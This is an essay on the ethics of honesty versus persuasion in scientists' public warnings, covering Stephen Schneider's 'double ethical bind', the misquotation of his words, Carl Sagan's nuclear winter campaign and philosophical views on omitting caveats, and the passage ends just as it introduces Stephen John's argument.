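# Honesty and persuasion in warning the public about catastrophic risks

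## Schneider's "double ethical bind"

The "double ethical bind" is the climatologist Stephen Schneider's name for the conflict scientists face, when they warn the public about an uncertain danger, between their duty to state every doubt about their findings and their wish for people to act. Suppose a volcanologist thinks there is a one in ten chance that the volcano above a town will erupt within the year, and a television reporter gives her fifteen seconds. If she says that an eruption is unlikely, that she has few instruments and that some colleagues put the chance lower, the town will probably do nothing. If she says that the volcano could bury the town, people may prepare. She has said nothing false, but many viewers will think an eruption is much more likely than she does, and if the year passes quietly they may not listen to her again.

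The conflict between honesty and persuasion is sharpest when the danger is a catastrophe for a whole country or the whole planet, because nobody wants to settle the doubts by waiting to see whether it happens. Scientists have faced this conflict over nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, and more recently over the possibility that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Schneider named it the "double ethical bind" in an argument about the weather.

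### The summer of 1988

Schneider (1945–2010) studied engineering and then plasma physics at Columbia University (Santer and Ehrlich, 2014, *Stephen Schneider*) and went on to work at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, Colorado. He talked to reporters more readily than most scientists of his time, and he knew how fickle their interest could be. During a heat wave in July 1980, NBC taped an interview with him for its Sunday programme *Meet the Press*, then dropped it to make room for four congressmen who wanted President Carter off the ticket (Columbia Journalism Review, 2010, *Stephen Schneider*). He also disagreed publicly with the astronomer Carl Sagan over nuclear winter, the severe cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. He told Chervin (2002, *Interview of Stephen H. Schneider*) that he did so partly because he feared that overstating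 the danger would damage scientists' credibility on global warming.

In 1988 heat and drought hit much of the United States, and reporters wanted someone to explain the drought. On 23 June James Hansen, who ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee that the Earth was warmer than at any time since instrumental measurements began, and that he could link the long-term warming to the greenhouse effect with high confidence (Hansen 1988, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*). A week later the environmental writer Donella Meadows described in a column how climatologists were flooded with press calls and called one another to discuss how to handle them (Meadows 1988). According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980*, a few outspoken scientists made the public fully aware of global warming that summer.

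In *The greenhouse effect and the U.S. summer of 1988*, an editorial for *Climatic Change* (volume 13, pages 113–115), Schneider (1988) reviewed that summer's coverage. He had founded the journal and had argued for years that carbon dioxide and other gases could change the climate, so he was pleased with the attention but not with the content. Television showed burning forests and dried-up rivers, and typically explained the greenhouse effect with a ten-second graphic in which yellow arrows of sunlight came down and fewer red arrows escaped to space. Most stories did not separate what researchers broadly accepted from what they thought speculative. The immediate cause of the drought in May and June was that the jet stream had moved out of position and sent storms up into Canada. Only the better stories raised the question of whether one year's weather could be attributed to a global trend.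 Schneider thought the link between the drought and global warming was gaining credibility simply because people kept repeating it.

This worried him because the next summer might be cold and wet, which he considered "by no means a remote possibility". The public would then lose interest, and scientists would lose some of their credibility. The Los Angeles Times (1988) asked on 1 September whether interest would fade once temperatures dropped.

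Schneider traced the problem to a conflict between scientists' loyalty to the scientific method and the wish most of them have to reduce harm. The method requires them to test ideas and watch for false ones, which fills their public statements with "ifs" and "buts". Reducing harm means promoting a view of how the world should be, and he thought scientists should be open about their values and put effort into promoting them. A twenty-second spot on national television could reach 50 million Americans but left no time for hedged statements. Schneider had no formula for balancing effectiveness and honesty, but he rejected silence because scientists who refused to speak would leave the task to others, some of whom would describe the science badly.

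### The *Discover* interview

The phrase became famous through an interview Schneider gave to the writer Jonathan Schell for the October 1989 issue of the magazine *Discover*. Schneider said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including all the doubts and caveats. But they are also human beings who would like to see the world a better place, he said, and reducing the risk of a climate disaster takes broad public support, which takes a great deal of media coverage. He concluded that scientists therefore have to offer scary scenarios, simplify, and say little about their doubts. No formula can solve this double ethical bind, he said, and each scientist has to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest". He added, "I hope that means being both."

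The interview passage makes the editorial's argument in fewer words and omits some important points. In 1988 Schneider had written that, for those who wanted coverage, getting it *usually* meant offering few caveats. In the interview this became something scientists "have to" do. The published passage also leaves out the requirement to declare one's values and his suggestions for escaping the bind, although he later said that he had explained those suggestions to Schell.

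Opponents of environmental regulation then cut the passage further. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) prints the full text beside the version that ran in a *Detroit News* editorial. The newspaper had removed the promise to tell the whole truth, the wish for a better world, the phrase "double ethical bind" and the closing hope. The remaining text went straight from the remark that scientists are human beings to the need to capture the public's imagination, which made Schneider seem to be laying out a plan. A 2009 search for the cut version found thousands of copies. When the blogger wrote to ask about it, Schneider called it "a major misquote".

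Julian Simon went further. He was a business professor at the University of Maryland who argued that resources were becoming more plentiful and that most environmental alarm was mistaken. In *Resources and Population*, a March 1996 article for the American Physical Society's newspaper, he accused some forecasters of knowingly exaggerating and gave Schneider as his example. The quotation he printed opens by advising scientists to "consider stretching the truth" to win support, which Schneider had never said. Simon also left out the hope Schneider had expressed at the end.

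In his reply, Schneider (1996) reported that Simon had told the editor, after the issue went to press, that these words were wrong, but had continued to defend the shortened passage as a fair statement of Schneider's views. Schneider had already objected to the partial quotation in a debate with Simon on Australian television in November 1995. His reply printed the whole passage, with the words Simon had invented in square brackets to show that Schneider had not said them. But DeSmog, a website that tracks campaigns against climate science, shows that a 2014 legal brief by Schnare and Riches presented the bracketed words as Schneider's own, left out the last sentence of the passage, and cited Schneider's correction as the source.

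Most people who repeated the quotation seem not to have checked the original. In *Google and the quote doctors*, the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2005), traced one version from the sociologist Frank Furedi back to Dick Taverne in the *Guardian*, and from there, he guessed, to *The Economist* and the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg. Lomborg used the shortened quotation but gave the full text in a footnote. Quiggin observed that Schneider's critics had done what they accused him of, dropping necessary qualifications to make their case more striking.

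### Does the full passage excuse exaggeration?

The dispute over Schneider's words is about which of several ways of misleading an audience he had in mind. Stating a falsehood means asserting something one believes to be untrue. A climatologist would have done this in 1988 by announcing that the greenhouse effect had certainly caused the drought, while knowing that nobody could tell. Leaving out a caveat means saying something one believes without mentioning a limit on it, as in "Summers like this will become more common" without adding that the forecast comes from models that may be wrong. Selective emphasis means choosing only the true statements that point in one direction, such as describing the driest projection for the Midwest and omitting the milder ones. Only the falsehood is a lie, but all three may leave the audience with the same mistaken belief.

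In the real passage, Schneider describes leaving out caveats, by saying little about one's doubts, and selective emphasis, by offering scary scenarios. He does not recommend falsehood there, or anything very close to it, though Simon's phrase "stretching the truth" implies that he did.

Some readers who knew the full text still found it damning. Steve LaBonne, a forensic scientist who commented under John Q's post, thought that hoping to be both honest and effective was not good enough. When he testifies in court, he states the limits of his results himself rather than waiting for cross-examination to expose them. He would not have objected if Schneider had said that scientists feel these temptations and must resist them. A commenter at ClimateSight wrote that the public gives weight to scientists because it expects them to follow the rules of science, whatever political goals they have as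 human beings.

Schneider told Bunting (2003), in *No grey areas in a green's world*, that his lines about scary scenarios were a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media. In the 1996 reply, he explained that "being honest" had meant covering all the caveats in depth and "being effective" had meant presenting all the plausible threats, and that nobody gets enough airtime for either. On this account, the balance is between two kinds of completeness and requires no deception.

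The opening of the passage supports him, since it equates honesty with including every doubt, and no twenty-second statement can do that. But lack of time explains only the missing caveats, not the scary scenarios, because a mild scenario takes no longer to describe. The passage justifies the scary scenarios by the need to win public support, and little in its wording suggests a joke. The editorial, which nobody has called a caricature, also describes trade-offs "among worthy but conflicting values", including honesty. So the critics have a point, though a smaller one than Simon made. Schneider did not recommend lying, but he did treat playing down doubts and choosing frightening cases as things a conscientious scientist might do to some degree, and he expressed a hope, whereas LaBonne wanted a rule. The passage does not settle whether leaving out a caveat wrongs the audience.

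In later years Schneider sounded stricter. He complained to Bunting that groups like Greenpeace "very often grab the worst case". In a televised discussion shortly before his death, partly reproduced in Curry's (2011) *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change*, he said that leaving out either the better cases or the worst ones would be irresponsible.

### Schneider's remedies

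Schneider thought that a good metaphor could convey urgency and doubt together. In the 1988 editorial he offered "climatic dice". Each summer's weather in a region is like a roll of dice with, say, 120 faces, some warm, some cold, some wet and some dry. A long weather record gives the odds of each. The greenhouse effect replaces some of the cold faces with warm ones. Fair dice can also produce a hot summer, so one hot summer cannot show that the dice are loaded.

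Suppose the fair dice have 40 hot, 40 average and 40 cold faces, and the loaded dice have 60 hot, 40 average and 20 cold. A hot summer has a chance of 1/3 on the fair dice and 1/2 on the loaded ones, so it is 1.5 times as likely if the dice are loaded. Someone who began by thinking the two equally probable should then be only 60% confident that the dice are loaded. A cold summer is half as likely on the loaded dice, so it should lower the same person's confidence from 50% to 33%, which does not come close to ruling out loading. Over many rolls these factors multiply. Thirty summers with 15 hot, 10 average and 5 cold give 1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵, or odds of about 14 to 1 that the dice are loaded.

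A scientist who had used this metaphor in 1988 would not have had to retract anything after a cold summer in 1989. The metaphor also shows the harm in waiting, because, as Schneider wrote, the longer people wait for enough rolls to be sure, the larger the change they will have to adapt to. The climatologist Judith Curry was unconvinced, arguing that metaphors do little for technically trained sceptics and suspecting that the aim was public support more than public understanding.

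His second remedy was for scientists who get only seconds on air to also write opinion pieces, longer articles and books, so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them. Schneider did this himself, with books on climate for general readers in 1976 and 1989 and later a website, Stanford University's *Understanding and Solving the Climate Change Problem*, which has a section on how to judge climate reporting. Curry fully agreed with this advice. But few people go on to the longer works, as Schneider admitted to Bunting and as the history of his own quotation shows. Those works still let a curious reader find out what a scientist meant, as the ClimateSight blogger did with one email.

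He also asked scientists to separate three questions. "What can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a choice about values. In the 1996 reply he urged scientists to warn their audiences of the difference. He did so himself in the television discussion that Curry reproduces, where he said he would not take 10% risks with the planet's life-support system and labelled this a personal view based on personal values. Curry believes that the bind affects only scientists who try to influence policy, not those who simply discuss their latest findings. But it seems to affect the second group too, because the volcanologist with fifteen seconds still has to choose what to leave out, even if she has no opinion on whether the town should evacuate.

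The question about the odds is not purely scientific, because a probability can be either a measured frequency or a personal degree of belief. If 20 of the last 100 summers in a region were dry, the measured chance of a dry summer is 20%. An expert who gives a 20% chance that the climate will have changed drastically by 2050 is stating how strongly they believe it, since there is no record from which to count. Schneider called the two kinds "objective" and "subjective", and he wanted scientists to say which kind they were offering and what it was based on.

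The dice comparison obscures this difference because it suggests that someone could count the faces, whereas a climatologist had to judge how many faces the greenhouse effect would change. Chris Russill, in a paper that Curry quotes at length, credits Schneider with moving beyond the dice in his later work and discussing subjective judgement openly. Russill also sees a drawback, which is that the more a warning rests on expert judgement, the more authority passes from the public to the experts. Schneider recognised this and accepted it as necessary. Curry considers Schneider's most significant effect on the debate to be the improved treatment of uncertainty in the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. But she complains that Schneider and his allies fell back on consensus and authority when they had to give the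 basis for their confidence.

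## How the nuclear winter findings were presented to the public

Schneider blamed the loss of caveats in 1988 partly on television, where a scientist gets twenty seconds. Carl Sagan had far more room when he warned of nuclear winter in 1983. He wrote an article of several pages for a Sunday magazine and a 36-page essay for a foreign-policy journal, and he spoke at a two-day conference in front of television cameras. Even so, he left out some important caveats, and later writers dropped others that he had kept.

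*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) describes how nuclear winter would develop, beginning with burning cities. The heat of the explosions ignites buildings, fuel stores and vegetation, and the fires give off smoke containing soot, which absorbs sunlight very well. Hot air carries the smoke upward, and sunlight then warms the dark particles and probably lifts them further. Rain washes out much of the smoke that stays low, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere is above the rain and can stay up for a long time while winds spread it around the globe. It blocks sunlight but lets heat from the ground escape to space, so the surface cools, most of all in the middle of continents. Nobody can test this whole sequence without a nuclear war.

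Two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, started the research after a Swedish environmental journal asked Crutzen for an article on what a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere. According to Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, they found that the ozone layer would suffer less than people had feared, and then thought of the smoke. Their 1982 paper predicted darkness but gave no temperatures. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan calculated the temperatures in a study that people soon called TTAPS, after their initials. The group had come to the subject through research on Mars, where measurements from a spacecraft that arrived during a global dust storm in 1971 showed that the dust warmed the air and cooled the ground.

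### Eight weeks before the paper

In April 1983 almost 100 scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to review the results in private. The public heard of them on 30 October, when *Parade*, a supplement carried by Sunday newspapers across the United States, ran Sagan's *Nuclear Winter* (1983) as its cover story. The cover showed a darkened globe and the question of whether nuclear war would be the end of the world. Martin puts the magazine's circulation at 30 million. The next day a conference on the long-term biological consequences of nuclear war opened in Washington, with a television link to scientists in Moscow. The study itself, *Nuclear winter* by Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), came out in *Science* on 23 December. The same issue carried a companion paper by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 others, *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (1983). Sagan's *Nuclear War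 and Climatic Catastrophe*, which discussed the consequences for policy, followed in the winter issue of *Foreign Affairs*. He had written it while the two *Science* papers were still in press.

The public had the conclusions for almost eight weeks before scientists who had not been at the private meeting could read the calculations. Martin estimates that the organisers also spent at least tens of thousands of dollars on publicity. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile account in a libertarian magazine, quotes a campaign member named Porter on their good luck with the news. The United States had just invaded Grenada, but the military restricted coverage, and reporters came home needing something else to write about.

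Sagan was well suited to lead the campaign because his television series *Cosmos* had made him the best-known scientist in the country. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, he contributed little to the calculations. His colleagues needed his fame partly for protection. Three of them worked at a NASA research centre whose director feared antagonising the Reagan administration, and Sagan persuaded the director to drop his objections.

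The conference organisers tried to keep policy out because they thought it would distract from the science. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who wrote about the event in *'The Dark Nuclear Winter'*, asked Sagan whether a country that struck first would be committing suicide. Sagan said that this was a policy question and he did not want to discuss it at length. When Nader pressed him, he said that a country that destroyed its enemy's missile silos would very probably have killed itself, even if the enemy never fired back. Martin thinks the rule against discussing policy helped the scientists' credibility, since they were hard to attack as long as people thought they were only reporting facts.

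### Temperature, threshold and extinction

Three claims did most to frighten people, and their wording changed from one publication to the next.

| Claim | *Parade*, 30 October | *Science*, 23 December | *Foreign Affairs*, winter 1983–84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling in a large war | Land falls to −25 °C "except for narrow strips of coastline" | Land "can reach" −15 to −25 °C in many of the simulated wars | Average for northern land away from coasts; winds might reduce the cooling by some 30% |
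| A 100-megaton war | "A mere 100 megatons" over cities, with no number of bombs | The threshold "may be very low", about 100 megatons over major cities | 1,000 bombs, with the centres of 100 cities burning |
| Human extinction | "A real possibility" | TTAPS: "a serious threat to human survivors". Ehrlich's group: "cannot be excluded" | Ehrlich's group quoted and credited; everyone's death "now seems possible" |

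The TTAPS temperatures are for land because the group's model was one-dimensional, following heat and smoke up and down through a column of air but not sideways. In reality, winds would carry warmth from the oceans onto the continents. Turco and colleagues mentioned this in the body of their paper, but Martin found that most readers took the numbers from the abstract and the tables. In *Parade*, Sagan kept the word "land", said that the oceans would not freeze, and admitted that winds would thin the smoke. But he did not say that the model ignored sideways movement, and he gave only the coldest figure in the range.

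In *Foreign Affairs*, Carl Sagan explained the one-dimensional model and said that winds might reduce the cooling over land from about 40 °C to about 30 °C. He then left this correction out of the rest of the essay, "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out an effect that would have kept the smoke in the air for longer, so he was not simply choosing whatever made things look worse. But adding a margin of safety to a forecast gives readers a number that the forecaster thinks is probably too high.

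Later accounts left out the word "land". Martin points out that Ehrlich's group had already applied the land temperatures to the whole globe when they worked out the biological effects. More than thirty years later, Smithsonian magazine reported that "average global temperatures could drop between 15º and 25º Celsius", although the original figures were for land only and were temperatures, not falls in temperature. As a rough calculation, if all the world's land cooled by 40 °C and the oceans, which cover 71% of the planet, cooled by 3 °C, the global average would fall by about 14 °C. The magazine's figure is therefore too high for the planet as a whole and much too low for the middle of a continent.

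Sagan's article in *Parade* presented the 100-megaton war less accurately than the temperatures. He told readers in the opening paragraph that a typical warhead has a yield of 2 megatons, so 100 megatons would have sounded to them like 50 bombs, but the calculation assumed 1,000 bombs of 0.1 megatons each, all on cities. He described this as less than 1% of the world's arsenals, which is correct by explosive power. By his own figures in *Foreign Affairs*, however, 1,000 warheads were more than 5% of the two superpowers' strategic warheads.

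Sagan's notes to the essay show how special the 100-megaton case was. He assumed that fire would consume 100,000 tonnes of material per square kilometre of inner city and that 3.3% of this, or 3,300 tonnes, would rise as smoke. He put the amount of smoke needed for severe effects at about 100 million tonnes, so roughly 30,000 square kilometres of inner city would have to burn. In the 5,000-megaton war that TTAPS used as its baseline, only 12,000 square kilometres of inner city burned, and most of the city smoke came from suburbs. The 3.3% was also three times the share used for inner cities in the baseline. Martin objected that any militarily realistic use of 100 megatons would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling.

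Turco and colleagues had written that the threshold for nuclear winter "may be" very low, but in *Parade* Sagan wrote that it *is* very low. In *Foreign Affairs* he put it at "very roughly around 500 to 2,000" warheads and used that number to argue for cutting the world's arsenals by more than 90%. He called the number crude, but he also drew it on a chart of the two superpowers' stockpiles and wrote that the United States had crossed a "Doomsday Threshold" around 1953. Later researchers dropped the idea of a sharp threshold or qualified it heavily. Martin's references for this include a 1986 international assessment that Turco and Ackerman co-authored.

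The extinction claim came from the biologists, not from TTAPS. In their abstract, Turco and colleagues warned only of a serious threat to survivors and to other species. Ehrlich's group wrote that the human population could conceivably fall to prehistoric levels or below, and that extinction "cannot be excluded". The abstract of *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war* describes this as the consensus of the biologists' meeting. Their main case was a 10,000-megaton war, twice the size of the TTAPS baseline, with severe assumptions. According to Martin, they raised extinction only in the paper's summary and conclusion.

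Sagan's phrase in *Parade*, "a real possibility", suggests that somebody has a reason to expect the outcome, whereas "cannot be excluded" means that nobody has shown it to be impossible. He presented the possibility as following from what many biologists believed, without mentioning that they had reached their view by considering a larger war. In *Foreign Affairs* he quoted the biologists at length, credited them and wrote that "we do not and cannot know that the worst would happen".

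Other people then strengthened the claim or attached it to the wrong paper. Nader's column carried the heading "Suicide of the Species". Smithsonian magazine used an ellipsis to join the TTAPS sentence about a serious threat to the biologists' sentence about extinction, and printed both as a single quotation from TTAPS. Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Winter* also credits TTAPS with the extinction phrase. NASA's catalogue entry for the TTAPS paper includes a summary stating that humans "may not survive the war". Sagan's opponents shortened the phrase too. A hostile post, *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), claims that Sagan went so far as to posit "the extinction of Homo sapiens", leaving out the "possibility" and the "cannot be excluded" that surrounded those words in the biologists' paper. Schneider's critics shortened his words in much the same way.

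### The critics and the replies

Some critics objected to the order of publication. Russell Seitz, then an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, claimed in 1986 that the study had sidestepped peer review, and a newspaper column that year called nuclear winter more propaganda than science. In reply, the TTAPS group defended the reviews of their work, and Sagan had already told *Parade*'s readers that more than 100 scientists had scrutinised the results. A letter in The Christian Science Monitor, *Scientists on nuclear winter*, pointed to a large international assessment that scientists, including some from American weapons laboratories, had reviewed at a workshop in 1985. That assessment is a good defence of the theory as it stood by then, but readers in October 1983 had to rely on Sagan's word.

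Review changed the study. Michael MacCracken, a climate modeller at a weapons laboratory, told Martin that the draft had used a 10,000-megaton war as its baseline and contained a factor-of-two error in smoke density. After receiving comments, the group corrected the error and also halved the size of the war. The two changes cancelled out, leaving the predicted consequences the same. Review may have worked properly, or the group may have adjusted its assumptions to keep its result. MacCracken's account is not enough to tell which.

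Martin, a social scientist who studied scientific disputes, thought that every choice in both *Science* papers leaned towards the worst case. Ehrlich's group, for example, stressed failed harvests but did not mention that food stocks would last much longer if people in rich countries ate grain instead of feeding it to animals. The group also did not explain how every last person would die. Martin asked how this would happen in Tasmania, an island far to the south with hydroelectric power, a small population and many sheep.

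The biologists wrote in their paper that they made this choice because decision-makers should know what the most dangerous wars could do. The TTAPS group had also modeled milder cases, including one in which 3,000 megatons hit missile silos without starting any fires, and the dust alone still cooled the land by about 10 °C for a time. Martin observed that the proponents wanted to show that a catastrophe might happen, while the critics wanted to know what would most likely happen. Worst cases are a sensible way to show what might happen if the audience knows that is their purpose, but *Parade*'s readers were not told.

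The MIT meteorologist Kerry Emanuel made the harshest attack from within atmospheric science. In *Nuclear winter*, published in *Nature*, Emanuel (1986) wrote that the subject had become notorious for its "lack of scientific integrity". He objected that the global models started with smoke already spread over a continent, although rain might remove much of it while it was still in the plume above each fire. Turco (1986), in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, answered the general charge that better models had overturned TTAPS, arguing that the newer models gave very similar falls in temperature in like-for-like comparisons. George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory". Sagan had thanked Rathjens in his *Foreign Affairs* essay, among those who had discussed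 it with him or reviewed a draft.

Seitz attacked the motives behind the nuclear winter warnings. He argued in *The National Interest*, and then in the *Wall Street Journal*, that supporters of the peace movement had presented conjecture as fact, and he quoted eminent physicists disparaging the science. Martin wrote to the physicists to check the quotations. Jonathan Katz confirmed that he had called the science humbug. Freeman Dyson did not believe he had said what Seitz reported, and Richard Feynman could not remember. Victor Weisskopf did not recall calling the science "terrible" but thought he might have called it unreliable, which was still his view.

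The TTAPS reply to Seitz was no more careful. Turco described him as a stock investment consultant who had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed paper, and Martin found both statements to be wrong. The group also told the *Wall Street Journal* that Kosta Tsipis of MIT "flatly denies the whole thing", referring to a story that a Soviet scientist had ridiculed the models. According to Tsipis's own memo, he had told Seitz about a Soviet scientist's objection to the one-dimensional model, and he thought Seitz had stretched it to cover the three-dimensional ones. Seitz maintained that he had confused nothing. Although the dispute was about honesty, Tsipis and Sagan deliberately left out the distinction between the models because they thought it would be too hard to explain to newspaper readers. They agreed on a simpler denial, which the group simplified again in the printed letter.

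Edward Teller, the physicist who had done most to promote the hydrogen bomb, argued in *Nature* in 1984 that the nuclear winter claims were exaggerated. Sagan replied in the same journal in 1985 with an article on "minimizing the consequences of nuclear war", and the two also debated the matter before members of Congress. Teller had a large stake in the dispute because he was a leading supporter of President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Sagan had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the shield would not prevent nuclear winter, because even 5 to 30% of the missiles getting through could be enough to cause one.

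Other critics also had earlier commitments. Martin notes that John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, had long written against prophets of environmental doom, and that the physicist Fred Singer had done calculations that played down the threat of supersonic aircraft to the ozone layer. Seitz wanted the United States to keep its military strength. On the other side, Ehrlich had been warning of ecological disaster since *The Population Bomb*, and the peace movement had created much of the demand for the research. These backgrounds helped Martin, whose own sympathies were with the peace movement, predict which uncertainties each scientist would stress, though he did not think they made a scientist wrong.

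Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider had worked on nuclear winter from early on and accepted the basic idea. Their three-dimensional model included the winds and oceans that TTAPS had left out, and in 1986 they wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the likely effects were better described as a "nuclear autumn". They did not accept that this refuted the theory. Scouras and colleagues report that many of the studies after TTAPS found less drastic effects, though most still found significant effects worldwide. The milder phrase corrected the claims that Sagan had made most vividly. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) places the greatest uncertainties in the first and last steps of the causal chain, how cities would burn and how societies would respond, and concludes that the uncertainties accumulate from one step to the next.

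### Sagan's own standard

Sagan opened his *Foreign Affairs* essay by arguing that, for people to take them seriously, apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims with lower stakes. This is a good rule and a fair standard for judging his campaign.

Sagan's presentation of the cooling was reasonably sound. By the end of 1983 he could point to half a dozen confirming calculations and to a National Academy of Sciences panel that had reached similar conclusions, and he had told the essay's readers about the model's main weakness. This was enough evidence to say that a large nuclear war might cause severe cooling, but not enough to support the figure of −25 °C. His presentation of the threshold was less sound, because the threshold rested heavily on one special case and he based a policy on it.

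The claim that nuclear war could cause human extinction had the least evidence behind it. It came from a consensus at a meeting, concerned a larger war, and came with no explanation of how everyone would die. By Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, it needed more support than anything else he wrote, but in *Parade* he stated it more strongly than the biologists had.

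Carl Sagan's second principle was in tension with the first. He wrote in *Parade* that scientists' habitual caution about announcing an effect works less well "when the lives of billions of people are at stake". In *Foreign Affairs* he added that it is wise to contemplate the worst when its probability is not extremely small. The two principles are compatible if the first governs what scientists assert and the second governs what governments do about it, because a government can sensibly prepare for a disaster without evidence that it will happen, as a family does when it buys fire insurance.

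Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people would be born over the next ten million years if the population stayed level and people lived for 100 years on average. By his reckoning, extinction would therefore be about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be as bad as the certainty of such a war. He could have told *Parade*'s readers only that extinction could not be ruled out and still have made the same case for cutting the arsenals. Overstating the odds did not strengthen his argument, though it may well have gained him attention.

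### What the campaign achieved

The campaign got Washington's attention. Sagan and other scientists, including critics, testified to Congress and its members several times in 1984 and 1985. Congress ordered the Department of Defense to report on nuclear winter and asked for a second report after receiving the first. It also required the government to seek joint studies with the Soviet Union. Researchers in four countries produced eleven full studies in about eight years, several of them with American government funding.

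It is much harder to show that the findings changed any policy. The Pentagon's 1985 report concluded that they "only strengthen" the existing aim of preventing nuclear war, which the department took to mean keeping deterrence as strong as before. Scouras and colleagues, citing the historian Paul Rubinson, report that Reagan used nuclear winter to justify his missile shield, while Soviet officials used it to attack the American idea of a limited nuclear war. Martin adds that the Australian government used it as a reason to keep American bases, since nobody would escape the effects anyway. A political scientist told Congress in 1984 that there was no public sign that the findings had influenced Soviet military doctrine.

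The best evidence that the nuclear winter findings had an effect comes from the Soviet side. Martin thought that some Soviet scientists close to Mikhail Gorbachev had used nuclear winter to influence his disarmament proposals, and Smithsonian magazine reports that Gorbachev named Sagan to Reagan in 1988 as a major influence. But a courteous remark about a famous American is weak evidence of why Gorbachev acted. The superpowers cut their arsenals deeply as the Cold War was ending, which would have been reason enough for the cuts. Scouras and colleagues, who drew on the histories by Rubinson and Lawrence Badash, found "no definitive evidence" that nuclear winter had a significant impact on them. Historians have mostly dismissed it as a political movement, though it arguably shaped the American argument over nuclear weapons and found a real audience in the Soviet Union.

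Sagan lost some of his standing among scientists because of the campaign, and his failed 1991 forecast about smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait gave the critics another argument. Martin suggests that the publicity moved ordinary people less than its organisers had hoped partly because most of the public already believed that a nuclear war would kill nearly everyone.

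## Is it ever right to leave out the caveats?

Sagan decided which doubts to leave out for *Parade*'s readers. Experts often do this. The economist Dani Rodrik has described how colleagues who disagree in seminars about the effects of trade agreements hide the disagreement from the public, on the principle "never provide ammunition to the barbarians", meaning people who do not understand the gains from trade. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, quotes Rodrik and suggests that experts talk to lay audiences this way by default. Philosophers disagree about whether experts are entitled to do so.

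### The case for saying less

The usual defence of leaving out caveats is that the stakes are too high to include them if a simple warning would save a town and a careful one would not. Scientists also have little time, and may face unscrupulous opponents. In *Trust of Science as a Public Collective Good*, Slater and Scholfield (2022) describe the commitment to tell the whole nuanced truth as a handicap against "merchants of doubt", people who dispute inconvenient findings on behalf of an industry or a cause. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whose book made that phrase famous, have complained that scientists tend to open with what they do not know instead of their main finding.

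So far this shows only that leaving out caveats is useful. But a listener who hears every doubt may also end up with a less accurate belief than one who hears a simple statement. The volcanologist from the earlier example puts the chance of an eruption this year at one in ten. Suppose she tells the reporter that an eruption is unlikely, and mentions her few instruments and some colleagues' lower estimates. All of this is true, but a viewer could reasonably conclude that the chance is one in a thousand. If she had said, "There is about a one in ten chance of an eruption this year, and it could bury the town", the viewer would have learned her estimate.

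The longer statement does worse partly because it contains no number, and "unlikely" can mean one in three or one in a million. Her caveats also all sound like reasons to relax. But with few instruments, she could as easily miss a danger as imagine one, so an honest account of her doubts would include the possibility that the chance is higher than one in ten. The example justifies dropping caveats that would push the listener's belief away from the speaker's own, but it doesn't justify saying "one in two".

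The physicist Richard Feynman asked scientists for "utter honesty", which The MIT Press Reader's *Scientific Integrity and the Ethics of 'Utter Honesty'* describes as more than not lying, since researchers must also volunteer whatever might count against their results. Feynman's reason was that other scientists need this information to judge a result. Someone watching a fifteen-second television clip has no use for most of it, so the same standard may not suit television.

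### Five principles and a rising sea

Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, offer a less demanding standard than Feynman's. They name five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, transparency about how a conclusion was reached, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusion is. They consider some of these valuable in themselves and others only means to an end, which scientists may trade against one another. They want scientists to make these trades according to principles, not case by case.

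Keohane and colleagues use the example of the sea-level forecast in the 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The sea rises because warming water expands, mountain glaciers melt, and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica melt or slide into the ocean. Scientists had no models that could predict changes in the sliding, which is the main concern in Antarctica. According to *An example of the importance of communicating uncertainty in a science-policy interface*, a summary by the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES, the assessment treated the ice sheets inconsistently with the other two processes, and the projections confused people. Keohane and colleagues thought the incomplete figures might have led some readers to underestimate the danger.

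The principles conflict here. The most precise statement would give a range for the processes that the models can calculate. But an engineer designing a sea wall wants to know how high the water might come, and that range leaves out part of the ice. The panel could satisfy the principles of transparency and stated uncertainty by adding a note on what the range excludes, and the engineer might still treat the top number as a maximum. "We cannot yet put an upper limit on the rise" is shorter and much less precise, but would probably serve the engineer better. Precision seems the best of the five principles to give up, because a vague true statement does less harm than a precise one that people misread.

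Sagan's −25 °C was also too precise for what his model could show, except that it made the danger look larger.

### Stephen John's argument

The philosopher Stephen John goes much further in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018). He denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent, and he thinks it is dangerous to believe they do.

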